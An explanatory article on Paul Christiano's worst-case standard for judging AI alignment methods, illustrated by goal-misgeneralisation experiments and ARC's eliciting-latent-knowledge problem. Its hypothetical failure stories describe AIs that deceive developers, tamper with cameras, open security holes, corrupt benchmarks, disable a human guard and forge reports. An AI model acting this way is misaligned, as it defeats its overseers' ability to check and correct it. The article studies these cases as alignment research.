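# The worst-case standard for judging AI alignment methods: success in every world consistent with the training data

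## Why training data do not settle what an AI has learned

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Researchers propose training methods meant to achieve this, and the worst-case standard is one rule for judging whether a method would work. Under this standard, a researcher rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it produces an AI that deceives its developers and resists their corrections.

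The rule comes from Paul Christiano (2021), who described it in *My research methodology* as the way he does his own work. Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), that December. The report tests a series of proposed methods for solving a single problem against the rule. ARC's announcement of the report presented the problem as part of a plan for "solving alignment in the worst case".

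The standard is based on the fact that many different machine learning models can fit the same training data equally well, and the data alone do not determine which of them training will produce.

### Training, loss and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set these numbers by training. They start from random values, run the network on examples, and measure how far its outputs fall from the desired ones. This measure is the loss. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the step many thousands of times. For a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$ and $n$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

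$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Developers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, among other things. They supply a reward, a number that measures how well the program is doing, instead of desired outputs to copy. Training pushes the program towards behaviour that collects more reward. High reward takes the place of low loss, and what follows applies to both kinds of training.

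Generalisation is how well a trained network does on inputs that were not in its training data. The usual check is to set some examples aside before training and test the network on them afterwards. Because these examples come from the same source as the training examples, a good score is evidence only that the network will do well on average on more inputs of the same kind.

A small example shows why training data do not settle what a model does on other kinds of input. Suppose the data are the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The formula $y = x$ fits them with zero loss. So does $y = x + k(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ for any number $k$, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At input 4, the first formula gives 4, while the second, with $k = 1$, gives 10. Checking at 1, 2 and 3 cannot distinguish the formulas, so a preference for $y = x$ must rest on other grounds, such as its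 simplicity.

Training procedures also favour some solutions over others, tendencies known as inductive biases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

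### Identical training, different models

Chance in training can produce differences between models that a standard test does not detect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. In one test, they trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. The 50 copies scored almost the same on the standard test set, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The harder pictures explain the lower average, but not why copies with the same design and training data differed so much more in their scores. A copy's score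 on the clean pictures also barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

The same thing happened with systems meant for practical use. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) further examines how such copies differ. Yang and Park trained 278 small networks on text statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as strings of characters, so a network had to learn the geography from the statements. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained each network further on a new task,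 computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each training question for this task were either all in the Americas or all outside them. When the test questions mixed the two groups, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

The two scores a developer would normally check did little to predict which networks would fail on mixed questions. The median network scored 89% on new unmixed questions, and networks that failed on mixed questions did as well on the unmixed ones as networks that succeeded. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss after the first training, only 2 were among the 15 that later generalised well, about as many as a random pick would give.

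Yang and Park also tried to transfer the ability from a good network to two of the poor ones. Training the poor networks to imitate the good one's outputs brought their predictions closer to its predictions but left their accuracy on mixed questions at about 7%. Training them to match its internal activity instead raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. So networks can agree on most outputs and still respond quite differently to later training, because they work differently inside. These were small networks in an artificial world, but Yang and Park found that copying internal activity also helped in two real language models, of 160 and 410 million parameters.

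### The agent that learned to go right

The failures so far have been plain errors, but a trained system can also stay competent and use its abilities for something nobody intended. The standard demonstration uses a video game.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to study how well agents (programs that choose actions) cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin.

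Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game for 200 million time steps. The agent saw only pixels. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and tested the agent without further training. It still navigated capably to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

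The reward was correct, since the developers gave it only for collecting coins. But on every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behaviour and earned the same reward, so the rewards could not reinforce one goal more than the other. Going right was presumably easier to learn.

A success rate alone can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that picks at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw the agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view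 behind it. The coin may still have had a slight influence, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would.

"Go to the wall at the end" fits the training levels as well as "go right" does. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward a situation will bring. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, but the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

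In another of their experiments, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to say which choice was right, because the training data were consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. The developers' intention would have to settle the question, and the training had not conveyed it.

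Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves as though it were pursuing a different goal. Langosco and colleagues reduced the failure in CoinRun by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent go for the coin far more often. They could do this because they knew which two goals the training levels had to distinguish.

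However, a few training examples that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute are not always enough to rule out the substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for scores that run from 0 to 1. If the two goals call for different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, pursuing the substitute can lower an agent's average score by at most $\alpha$. Training that accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore accept this agent when $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The paper also found that training produces the wrong goal less often, though still sometimes, when it seeks out the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026)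 has since shown, so far only in toy mazes, that an agent's training history partly predicts which goals it will pursue in new settings.

### Judging a method before the outcome is known

An alignment algorithm, also called a method or training strategy, is a training procedure meant to make an AI do what its developers intend. Adding levels with a randomly placed coin to the training data is a small-scale example. Proposals for more capable systems usually concern what to reward, who gives the feedback, or which internal features of the network to encourage or penalise.

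Christiano is concerned with a narrow class of the ways such a procedure can fail. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct its behaviour. The CoinRun agent does not qualify because, although it had the wrong goal, it hid nothing and was easy to retrain. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant information does not qualify either.

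Suppose someone proposes an alignment algorithm for an AI much more capable than today's. Several models would fit its training data, including one that does what the developers intend everywhere and one that gives the same outputs throughout training but deceives them in some situation that training did not include. Christiano points out that most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on which of these models would emerge, and so on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how both change as the networks grow. Langosco and colleagues could train their agent, then move the coin and see which goal it had learned. But anyone assessing a method for an AI that does not yet exist must judge it before knowing which of the fitting models training will produce.

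In the ARC report, Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that guards a diamond. Its developers train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening in the room, but they can check its answers only in cases simple enough for a person to follow. One possible reporter gives what the AI has worked out about the room, while another gives what a person would conclude from the camera footage. If the people who write the training answers make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on every training question and have identical loss. They differ only when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that no person could spot. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find, and they consider this reason enough to look for either an argument that the method will not fail or a different method.

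## The standard and its parts

In general form, the rule that Christiano and colleagues applied to the reporter concerns a method $M$ and a set of admitted worlds $W$. A world $w$ is a full specification of the facts that decide how the method turns out. Write $E(M, w)$ if running $M$ in $w$ produces an egregiously misaligned AI. Write $U(M, w)$ if the result is uncompetitive, meaning that it costs much more or performs much worse than an AI trained in the ordinary way, without safety measures. Then:

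$$M \text{ passes} \iff \text{for every } w \in W, \text{ neither } E(M, w) \text{ nor } U(M, w)$$

The standard does not use probabilities. If $M$ fails in even one world in $W$, however unlikely, it fails the standard, and that world is a counterexample.

Researchers are looking for one method that succeeds in every world. Finding a separate method for each world would be easier, but developers who can't tell which world they are in wouldn't know which method to use. The one method can still include measurements. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects most workable schemes to depend on quantities that developers must estimate by experiment. The method can therefore do different things in two worlds, but only if developers can observe a difference between them.

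A reply in the comments on Christiano's post describes the search for such a method in the same way and compares it to counterexample-guided techniques in programming-language research. The searcher starts with any method and an empty list of worlds, finds a world in which the method fails, and adds it to the list. The next method has to succeed in every world on the list, and the searcher then looks for a new world in which it fails. The list stays short, so no step requires thinking about all methods and all worlds at once.

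### What differs from world to world

A full description of a world would be endless, but most of it is irrelevant. Christiano and colleagues leave out who is president in 2024, for example, because it has no plausible bearing on whether a training strategy works. In their test case with the diamond, they specify how the AI's prediction model works internally and how the people who write the training answers arrive at them. The outcome depends on facts like these, including what a network has learned, what it could have learned more easily, and what its trainers understood. Developers can't observe any of them directly.

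A failure story must be consistent with the training data, so the dangerous model in it has to get through training. Given only the claim that some algorithm ends in disaster, Christiano first tries to specify what kind of model the training produced. This model must do well on the training data and plausibly do harm outside them. He then tries to rule out the story by showing that some other model would score better, or that gradient descent would find another one more easily. The CoinRun agent that ran right could feature in a counterexample, but one that always ran left could not, because it would have earned no reward on the training levels.

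The data here include everything the developers observe while training the model, not only the loss. If they also test it on held-out examples or inspect its internal activity, those results count as data too. Each extra check rules out some worlds, leaving those in which a dangerous model would pass every check.

### Two ways to fail

Under the standard, only egregious misalignment counts as a failure, and a general misgiving is not enough to reject a method. One commenter suggested that the worry that developers can't fully control which patterns of thought a model learns would apply to any proposal. Christiano answered that he wants a failure story to end with something bad happening and to explain how the model's thinking leads there. In the ARC report, Christiano and colleagues similarly look for clear-cut failures and set aside cases where an observer could only call the AI's answer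 a possible mistake.

Without the competitiveness clause, the standard would be trivial to meet, because a method that trains an AI to do nothing never produces a deceptive one. The clause also has a practical purpose. Christiano and colleagues consider not building AI systems that pick plans too complicated for people to follow. But they worry that such systems may be very effective, which would create strong incentives to build them, and that someone might deploy them despite the risk. An uncompetitive alignment method would leave the same incentives in place.

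A competitive method has to yield a system about as useful as an unaligned benchmark for not much more money. Christiano's benchmark is an AI that watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any sequence of its actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos rate highly. The limit on extra expense is not precise. The ARC report allows only a small amount of computation beyond what the benchmark needs for training, and Christiano notes that it matters a great deal whether an aligned system is 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive, a question only experiments could settle.

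Avoiding one of the two failures often leads to the other. Iterated amplification is a proposal in which AI assistants help people evaluate the consequences of a plan. In Christiano's story against it, an AI learns a model of the world from a vast number of videos, and the model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. The assistants cannot check the model because the search that found it is too large for them to repeat or break into pieces. If the developers refuse to use the model, they give up predictions that are worth a lot of money and have no close substitute, and the method is uncompetitive. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside the camera's view eventually hack the camera, and nobody can tell that the plan is bad.

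### Three methods in three worlds

A made-up numerical example shows how the standard differs from more familiar ways of choosing a method. Suppose that three worlds would look the same to the developers throughout training, but someone has assigned each a probability. A score of 0 means egregious misalignment, and 30 is the lowest score that counts as competitive.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Chance of passing | Expected score | Passes in every world |
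|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | | |
| Method A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 70 | No |
| Method B | 90 | 80 | 0 | 0.9 | 79 | No |
| Method C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 | Yes |

The expected score weights each result by the probability of its world, so for B it is $0.7 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 0 = 79$. B has the best expected score and a 90% chance of avoiding failure, but it fails the worst-case standard because it scores 0 in world 3. It would still fail if world 3 had a probability of one in a million. Only C passes. A method that scored 31 everywhere would also pass, because the standard sets a minimum score and does not rank the methods that reach it. Maximin, by contrast, chooses the option whose worst outcome is best.

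B's lead over C in expected score depends on scoring egregious misalignment as 0, which is generous. If it is scored as $x$, B's expected score is $79 + 0.1x$, which is below C's 40 when $x$ is less than $-390$. Someone who thinks a deceptive AI would be that bad will also prefer C on expected score. But they would switch back to B if they learned that world 3 was improbable enough, while someone applying the worst-case standard would still choose C.

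The table also shows how the choice of $W$ affects which methods pass. If $W$ contained only world 1, all three methods would pass. Adding world 2 eliminates A, and adding world 3 eliminates B. In general, if $W \subseteq W'$, any method that succeeds throughout $W'$ also succeeds throughout $W$, so enlarging $W$ can eliminate methods but never add any. Every method passes when $W$ is empty, and perhaps none passes when $W$ contains every describable world.

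### Which worlds count

Whether a method meets the standard therefore depends heavily on which worlds $W$ includes. Christiano and colleagues include a very wide range. They defend one of their test cases by saying that it "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible", and add that the training strategy must not fail there, however unlikely the case is. A method's defender can still ask for more detail and look for inconsistencies, or argue that training would have found the intended model.

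Christiano accepts a story if it is plausible, and he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", so the burden of proof falls on the person defending the method. In his story against the unaligned benchmark, for example, the prediction model represents reality more accurately than the people who rate its videos do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model predicts but the raters can't see, and then use that influence to make the cameras show a convincing fiction. The fiction can look better than any future the AI could bring about, so the search selects one of these plans. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He rejected the method because he saw nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world.

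To test a story, he adds detail. Perhaps the AI changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole people can't understand, then sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Perhaps the developers wanted it to design a new computing cluster, and it corrupted the benchmarks they were using to estimate its performance. If a detail reveals that the story was incoherent, he backtracks. But nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he eventually has to stop and accept that the story seems plausible enough. He agrees that this takes discretion. The commenter who had raised the general worry about patterns of thought replied that this was the part he could not yet reproduce. He has a point, because two careful people could disagree about when to stop, and so about whether a method has failed.

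One good failure story is enough to reject a method, but failing to find one doesn't establish that the method works in every world. Another commenter noticed that Christiano is looking for a method for which nobody can *think* of a failure, which is a weaker requirement than having no failures. Christiano replied that the difference wouldn't matter until someone found such a method, which seemed a long way off. Once someone did, researchers would switch to trying to explain why no failure story can exist. He doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. At best, he expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, followed by a lot of practical testing.

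### The AI that simulates atoms

One of Christiano's stories shows how far he is prepared to stretch plausibility, and what happens when a story breaks. Its target is imitative generalisation. Gradient descent normally searches among models that no person can read. In imitative generalisation, developers search instead for a model $m$ that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and that lets those people predict the same data $D$. In simplified form, they want the $m$ that maximises

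$$\log P(m) + \log P(D \mid m)$$

where $P(m)$ is how probable the people find the model before seeing the data, and $P(D \mid m)$ is how probable the data are if the model is right. The hope is that people who can predict a video this way will also be able to tell whether someone is hacking the camera.

Suppose the AI's model of the world is a low-level one, made up of facts about atoms, and it predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating them. Suppose also that there is an easy way to read the data off this simulation, for instance by looking up the bits in the simulated version of the developers' computer. Any model that lets people predict the video then has to contain all the low-level facts. Adding facts about how the atoms make up people and cameras lowers the first term, because a longer list of claims is less probable, and leaves the second term unchanged, because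 the predictions were already as good as they could be. So the search leaves those facts out, and people end up with a model that predicts each pixel but from which they learn nothing about the things they care about.

Christiano later found that the story was inconsistent. The simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, and a computer can't run a detailed low-level simulation of a world that contains itself. This ruled out the original counterexample, but not variants of it. He argued that an AI must reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but that its model could still be lower-level than anything people are used to, or simpler but alien. These variants involve no self-simulation, and the facts are still missing for the same reason as before. He concluded that something like this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the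 method.

One reader asked why this would lead to egregious misalignment, since people would surely notice that they could not predict anything they cared about and send the AI back to look for a better model. The story against iterated amplification suggests a possible answer. If the low-level model is the best one available, developers must either reject it and accept worse performance, or use it without being able to see what its plans really do. This answer depends on the story's assumption that no comparably good model is one people can understand.

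Christiano grants that neural networks don't learn to simulate physics atom by atom in practice. He defends considering such cases because a technique that fails for simple kinds of thinking is unlikely to work for complicated ones. A larger and messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. The simple models in his stories are still supposed to be very capable, and he considers a story implausible if its model is too weak to, for example, use language or roughly understand what people want.

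### Shrinking the set by assumption

When every known method looks doomed and he can't think of a new one, Christiano goes back through the failure stories. If they conflict with something he believes about the world, he may state that belief as an explicit assumption and drop every story that violates it. This restricts $W$ to the part where the assumption holds, so more methods may pass. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI could gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI by copying its strategies. A method that passes only under an assumption is safe only if the assumption is true, but stating the assumption lets other researchers see what they would have to check.

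A commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks. The agent would fail if its prediction model wrongly forecast that it could remove its own interlocks and carry on undamaged. He proposed to assume that this error was theoretically possible but very improbable, and asked whether that was enough to dismiss the failure story. By the ARC report's wording it is not, since an improbable case still counts. But people who assume strategy stealing do something similar. Physics does not guarantee strategy stealing either, and they presumably assume it because they find it likely. They differ mostly in stating explicitly which worlds they are giving up on.

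### How strict is strict enough

In the comments on *My research methodology*, a reader tried to place Christiano's approach on a scale of five levels, each with a different condition for being satisfied with an alignment scheme:

1. Naive alignment: someone can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: people have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
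3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: in addition, they can write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each highly likely to be true.

The reader expected many AI companies to stop at the first level and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to stop at the second. They associated the fifth with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long studied the risks of advanced AI, and saw traces of it in Christiano's approach too. In the invented table, all three methods would meet the typical-case condition, because even A has only a 0.3 probability of failing.

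The reader also asked what "plausible" meant, since a loose reading would turn the third level into the fourth and a strict one would bring it closer to the second. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between the third and fourth. He considered plausibility a matter of degree and saw no need for a firm line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure kept getting less plausible until it was obviously out of the question. He regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process. After trying for a while to find a failure, researchers can start asking why failures seem impossible and try to argue that there are none. The further they go in that direction, the more he expects experiments to replace theory.

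This answer fits the way he works, but it means the set $W$ in the formal statement has no fixed boundary. The ARC report's phrase about logic and physics nearly matches the reader's description of ordinary paranoia, so in practice the method called "worst-case" covers at least two levels of the scale.

### Other meanings of "worst case"

People in AI safety use "worst case" for several different concerns. One is the worst input to a single existing model. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that developers usually train for good average performance, which may do little to control rare events. An assistant that is safe in general would still be catastrophic if it ever suggested an action that caused needless harm on a large scale. Current techniques for estimating this risk rely on finding inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, but there may be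 far too many possible inputs to search. Here the parameters $\theta$ are fixed, and the question is whether $f_\theta(x)$ is acceptable for every input $x$. Under Christiano's standard, the model itself differs from world to world. Verifying one trained model on every possible input therefore wouldn't show whether the same method would produce a safe model the next time.

People also use the phrase to mean assuming that a given model is hostile. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris observes that people often propose to assume that things will go as badly as possible, and that they conflate several distinct reasons for doing so. One is that something is optimising against you. An engineer who plans for a hostile model takes its intentions as given and designs safeguards that it can't get around. Christiano's standard applies earlier, to whether a training method could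 produce such a model. Under his standard, the worst world in $W$ matters because the developers can't rule it out, even if no opponent is steering them towards it.

Finally, *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the term for technical work to prevent the worst outcomes, in particular suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI under full human control might still cause such suffering, for example if a conflict between AI systems escalated, or if another agent created suffering to extort the AI. A method could therefore pass Christiano's standard and do nothing about these dangers. The post also describes fail-safe measures, which are meant to ensure that if alignment fails, the failure at least does not involve vast suffering. Such a measure could succeed completely with an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction, even though the training method would fail Christiano's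 standard.

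## The standard at work on one problem: getting an AI to report what it knows

Christiano and colleagues use the AI that guards a diamond to study how to get an AI to report facts it has worked out but its developers can't check. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

### The vault and its camera

The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and mechanical defences. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the defences combine in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so an AI operates them. The AI's design is a small-scale version of the unaligned benchmark. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast people would rate highly.

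A video may show a diamond on its pedestal because the vault stopped a thief or because the thief left a fake. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, the thief instead tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. People who see only the video approve, so training rewards the AI for letting the thief succeed, even if it could easily have stopped him.

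More cameras would help, and so would a guard who inspects the vault in person. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but don't want to depend on them, because they may fail against an AI with sophisticated enough plans, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. The guard is effectively another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the inspection report itself.

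If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a complicated theft, something in its calculations must reflect that the picture no longer shows the room, however the trick works. This is the latent knowledge. The reporter shares those calculations, so it has the information it needs to pass this knowledge on. If people could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an accurate "no", they could reject the plan without understanding the trick.

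### The builder and the breaker

The search for a way to train the reporter is a game with two roles, and a round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the method might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the method should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
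5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, either by asking for more detail and finding an inconsistency or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder can often revise the description of the good reporter before having to find a new method. Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end either with a method that appears to work on paper and is ready for practical tests, or with a test case that defeats every method they can think of and undermines their intuition that the problem has a solution.

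Both players leave many details unspecified. The breaker usually tries to defeat a whole family of methods at once, and the builder fills in details only if the breaker finds this difficult. As in an informal mathematical proof, leaving out details is acceptable if the players expect to be able to supply them on request.

To win, the breaker needs a bad reporter that training might plausibly find, not just any function that fits the data. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" would fit every example from 2021. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect ordinary techniques for improving generalisation to deal with them.

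### Two reporters for the same data

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, and when it tampers with the camera, it does so crudely enough for people to notice, so they can label all these examples confidently. The predictor must already understand the situation to make its forecast, so the easiest way for the reporter to answer the questions may be to put that understanding into words. A reporter that learned to do this would also answer the hard questions honestly.

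In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people who write the labels each reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of linked probabilities. Each node stands for a quantity, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node comes with a rule for how probable its values are, given the values of the nodes that point to it (its parents). Together these rules give the probability of any complete description of the situation:

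$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big)$$

To predict the later video, the predictor sets the nodes for the early video and the planned actions to their known values. It then works out the probabilities of the other nodes' values given these, which is called inference, and reads off the later video. The people do the same in their own network, except that they have also seen the later video. They answer a question by looking at the nodes it concerns.

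The builder wants a reporter that computes each human node from the predictor's nodes. For example, the human network might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space. The reporter can search those points for the diamond and pick the value that matches its location. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

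The breaker's alternative is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then does inference in the human network to work out what a person would conclude from them. People get the easy questions right, so both reporters give the same answers on them.

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows how much the answers of the human simulator and the direct translator can differ elsewhere. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping it. The vault's actions also have a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe regardless. Suppose now that the actions include repeatedly accessing one memory location, which corrupts nearby memory and helps to disable the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49% chance to tampering. People notice the repeated access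 but don't see its significance, so they still put the chance at 1%. If the video then shows a diamond, the human simulator reports about a 50% chance that the diamond is there, because a person would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The direct translator reports about 2%, because in the predictor's network nearly all such videos result from tampering.

Mistakes in the labels add to the problem, because if a labeller is ever fooled, the human simulator copies the error and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside. They see promising ways to reduce errors, such as finding the few examples that push training hardest towards the human simulator and relabelling them more carefully. They think the more fundamental obstacle is that even perfect labels would not determine which of the two reporters training produces.

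### What counts as a failure

For a counterexample to be valid, the trained system must give a bad answer despite knowing better. The breaker has to show three things:

- The system understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually the question is about something concrete that people can easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room, even if they couldn't have followed the events that led up to it.
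- It knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

These conditions rule out cases that depend on how a word is defined. If a thief steals the diamond and leaves a fake, nobody will dispute that the diamond is gone. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could argue indefinitely about whether it is still the same diamond, so the breaker can't use that case.

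The same distinction applies to events that people lack the concepts to describe. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter attribute this to chance, since people have no better explanation of how anyone picks a random number. But suppose someone asks him for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of his brain makes him say "Paris". The reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he answered this way because he learned it at school, since people have a definite explanation in mind for this answer and it is false.

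The hardest condition to make precise is that the system knows its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and leave the decision to human judgement. They do list some signs of it, for example that a feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and that this is part of the reason the AI gets a low loss. In the Bayes net test case, the probability of tampering can be read off a node, but knowledge is harder to identify in real networks. *two challenges for elk* points out that an AI's beliefs are hard to tell from its other representations. A predictor that can forecast human behaviour, for instance, must also represent what people believe, so activity that corresponds to "the diamond is safe" might represent the fact or somebody's opinion. This matters less for rejecting methods than for accepting one, since every method in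 the exercise fails in a case where the system clearly knew its answer was wrong.

### Better labels

The human simulator fits the data because the labels record what people conclude from watching the video. The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one. An observer checks for three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

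But the operator's plan uses only ideas that people already have. The breaker describes an improved human simulator, a reporter that still reasons in the human network but more thoroughly than the observer, checking for all hundred weaknesses. It catches the operator's tricks except those the predictor has missed, which the direct translator would miss too. Perfect inference in the human network would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to do as well as it can. No training example now favours the direct translator. If the AI later finds an attack that depends on something missing from the human network altogether, such as a property of transistors that corrupts memory under innocent-looking conditions, the improved human simulator will say that the diamond is safe.

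The next step is to extend what people know. AI assistants could run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results, and the operator could use the new knowledge to devise attacks that nobody could have thought of before. Iterated amplification is one proposal for training such assistants. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing positions before a human judge. These methods try to keep the assistants safe by breaking a task into parts small enough for people to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants report their findings honestly.

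The breaker instead attacks the amount of computation required. Gradient descent found the predictor's network because that network explained the data well. Science, even automated science, improves the human network through changes that people understand. There is no particular reason to expect both to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. A future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If so, developers who have to remain competitive can do only part of the science they need. A reporter that reasons in the best network people can acquire with the available computation will pass every check they can make, but it will fail when the AI exploits something that network doesn't capture.

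This counterexample depends on the competitiveness clause. With no limit on computation, the assistants could keep teaching people until the gap closed. The builder could also answer the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, about as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues accept this reply as legitimate but don't see how anyone would make the argument.

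If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people might use it to update their own beliefs. This is imitative generalisation again, applied to the human network, and it should give people the best network attainable within the budget. An operator who reasons with that network can then label attacks that they could not have recognised through ordinary science.

The breaker replies that the best network may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, or may keep the old nodes but change what they mean, which could be worse because people might not notice. People would then be able to predict the video extremely well but unable to label anything except the video. Forcing the search to keep familiar concepts may again put the method at a disadvantage, since the network that predicts best may lack them.

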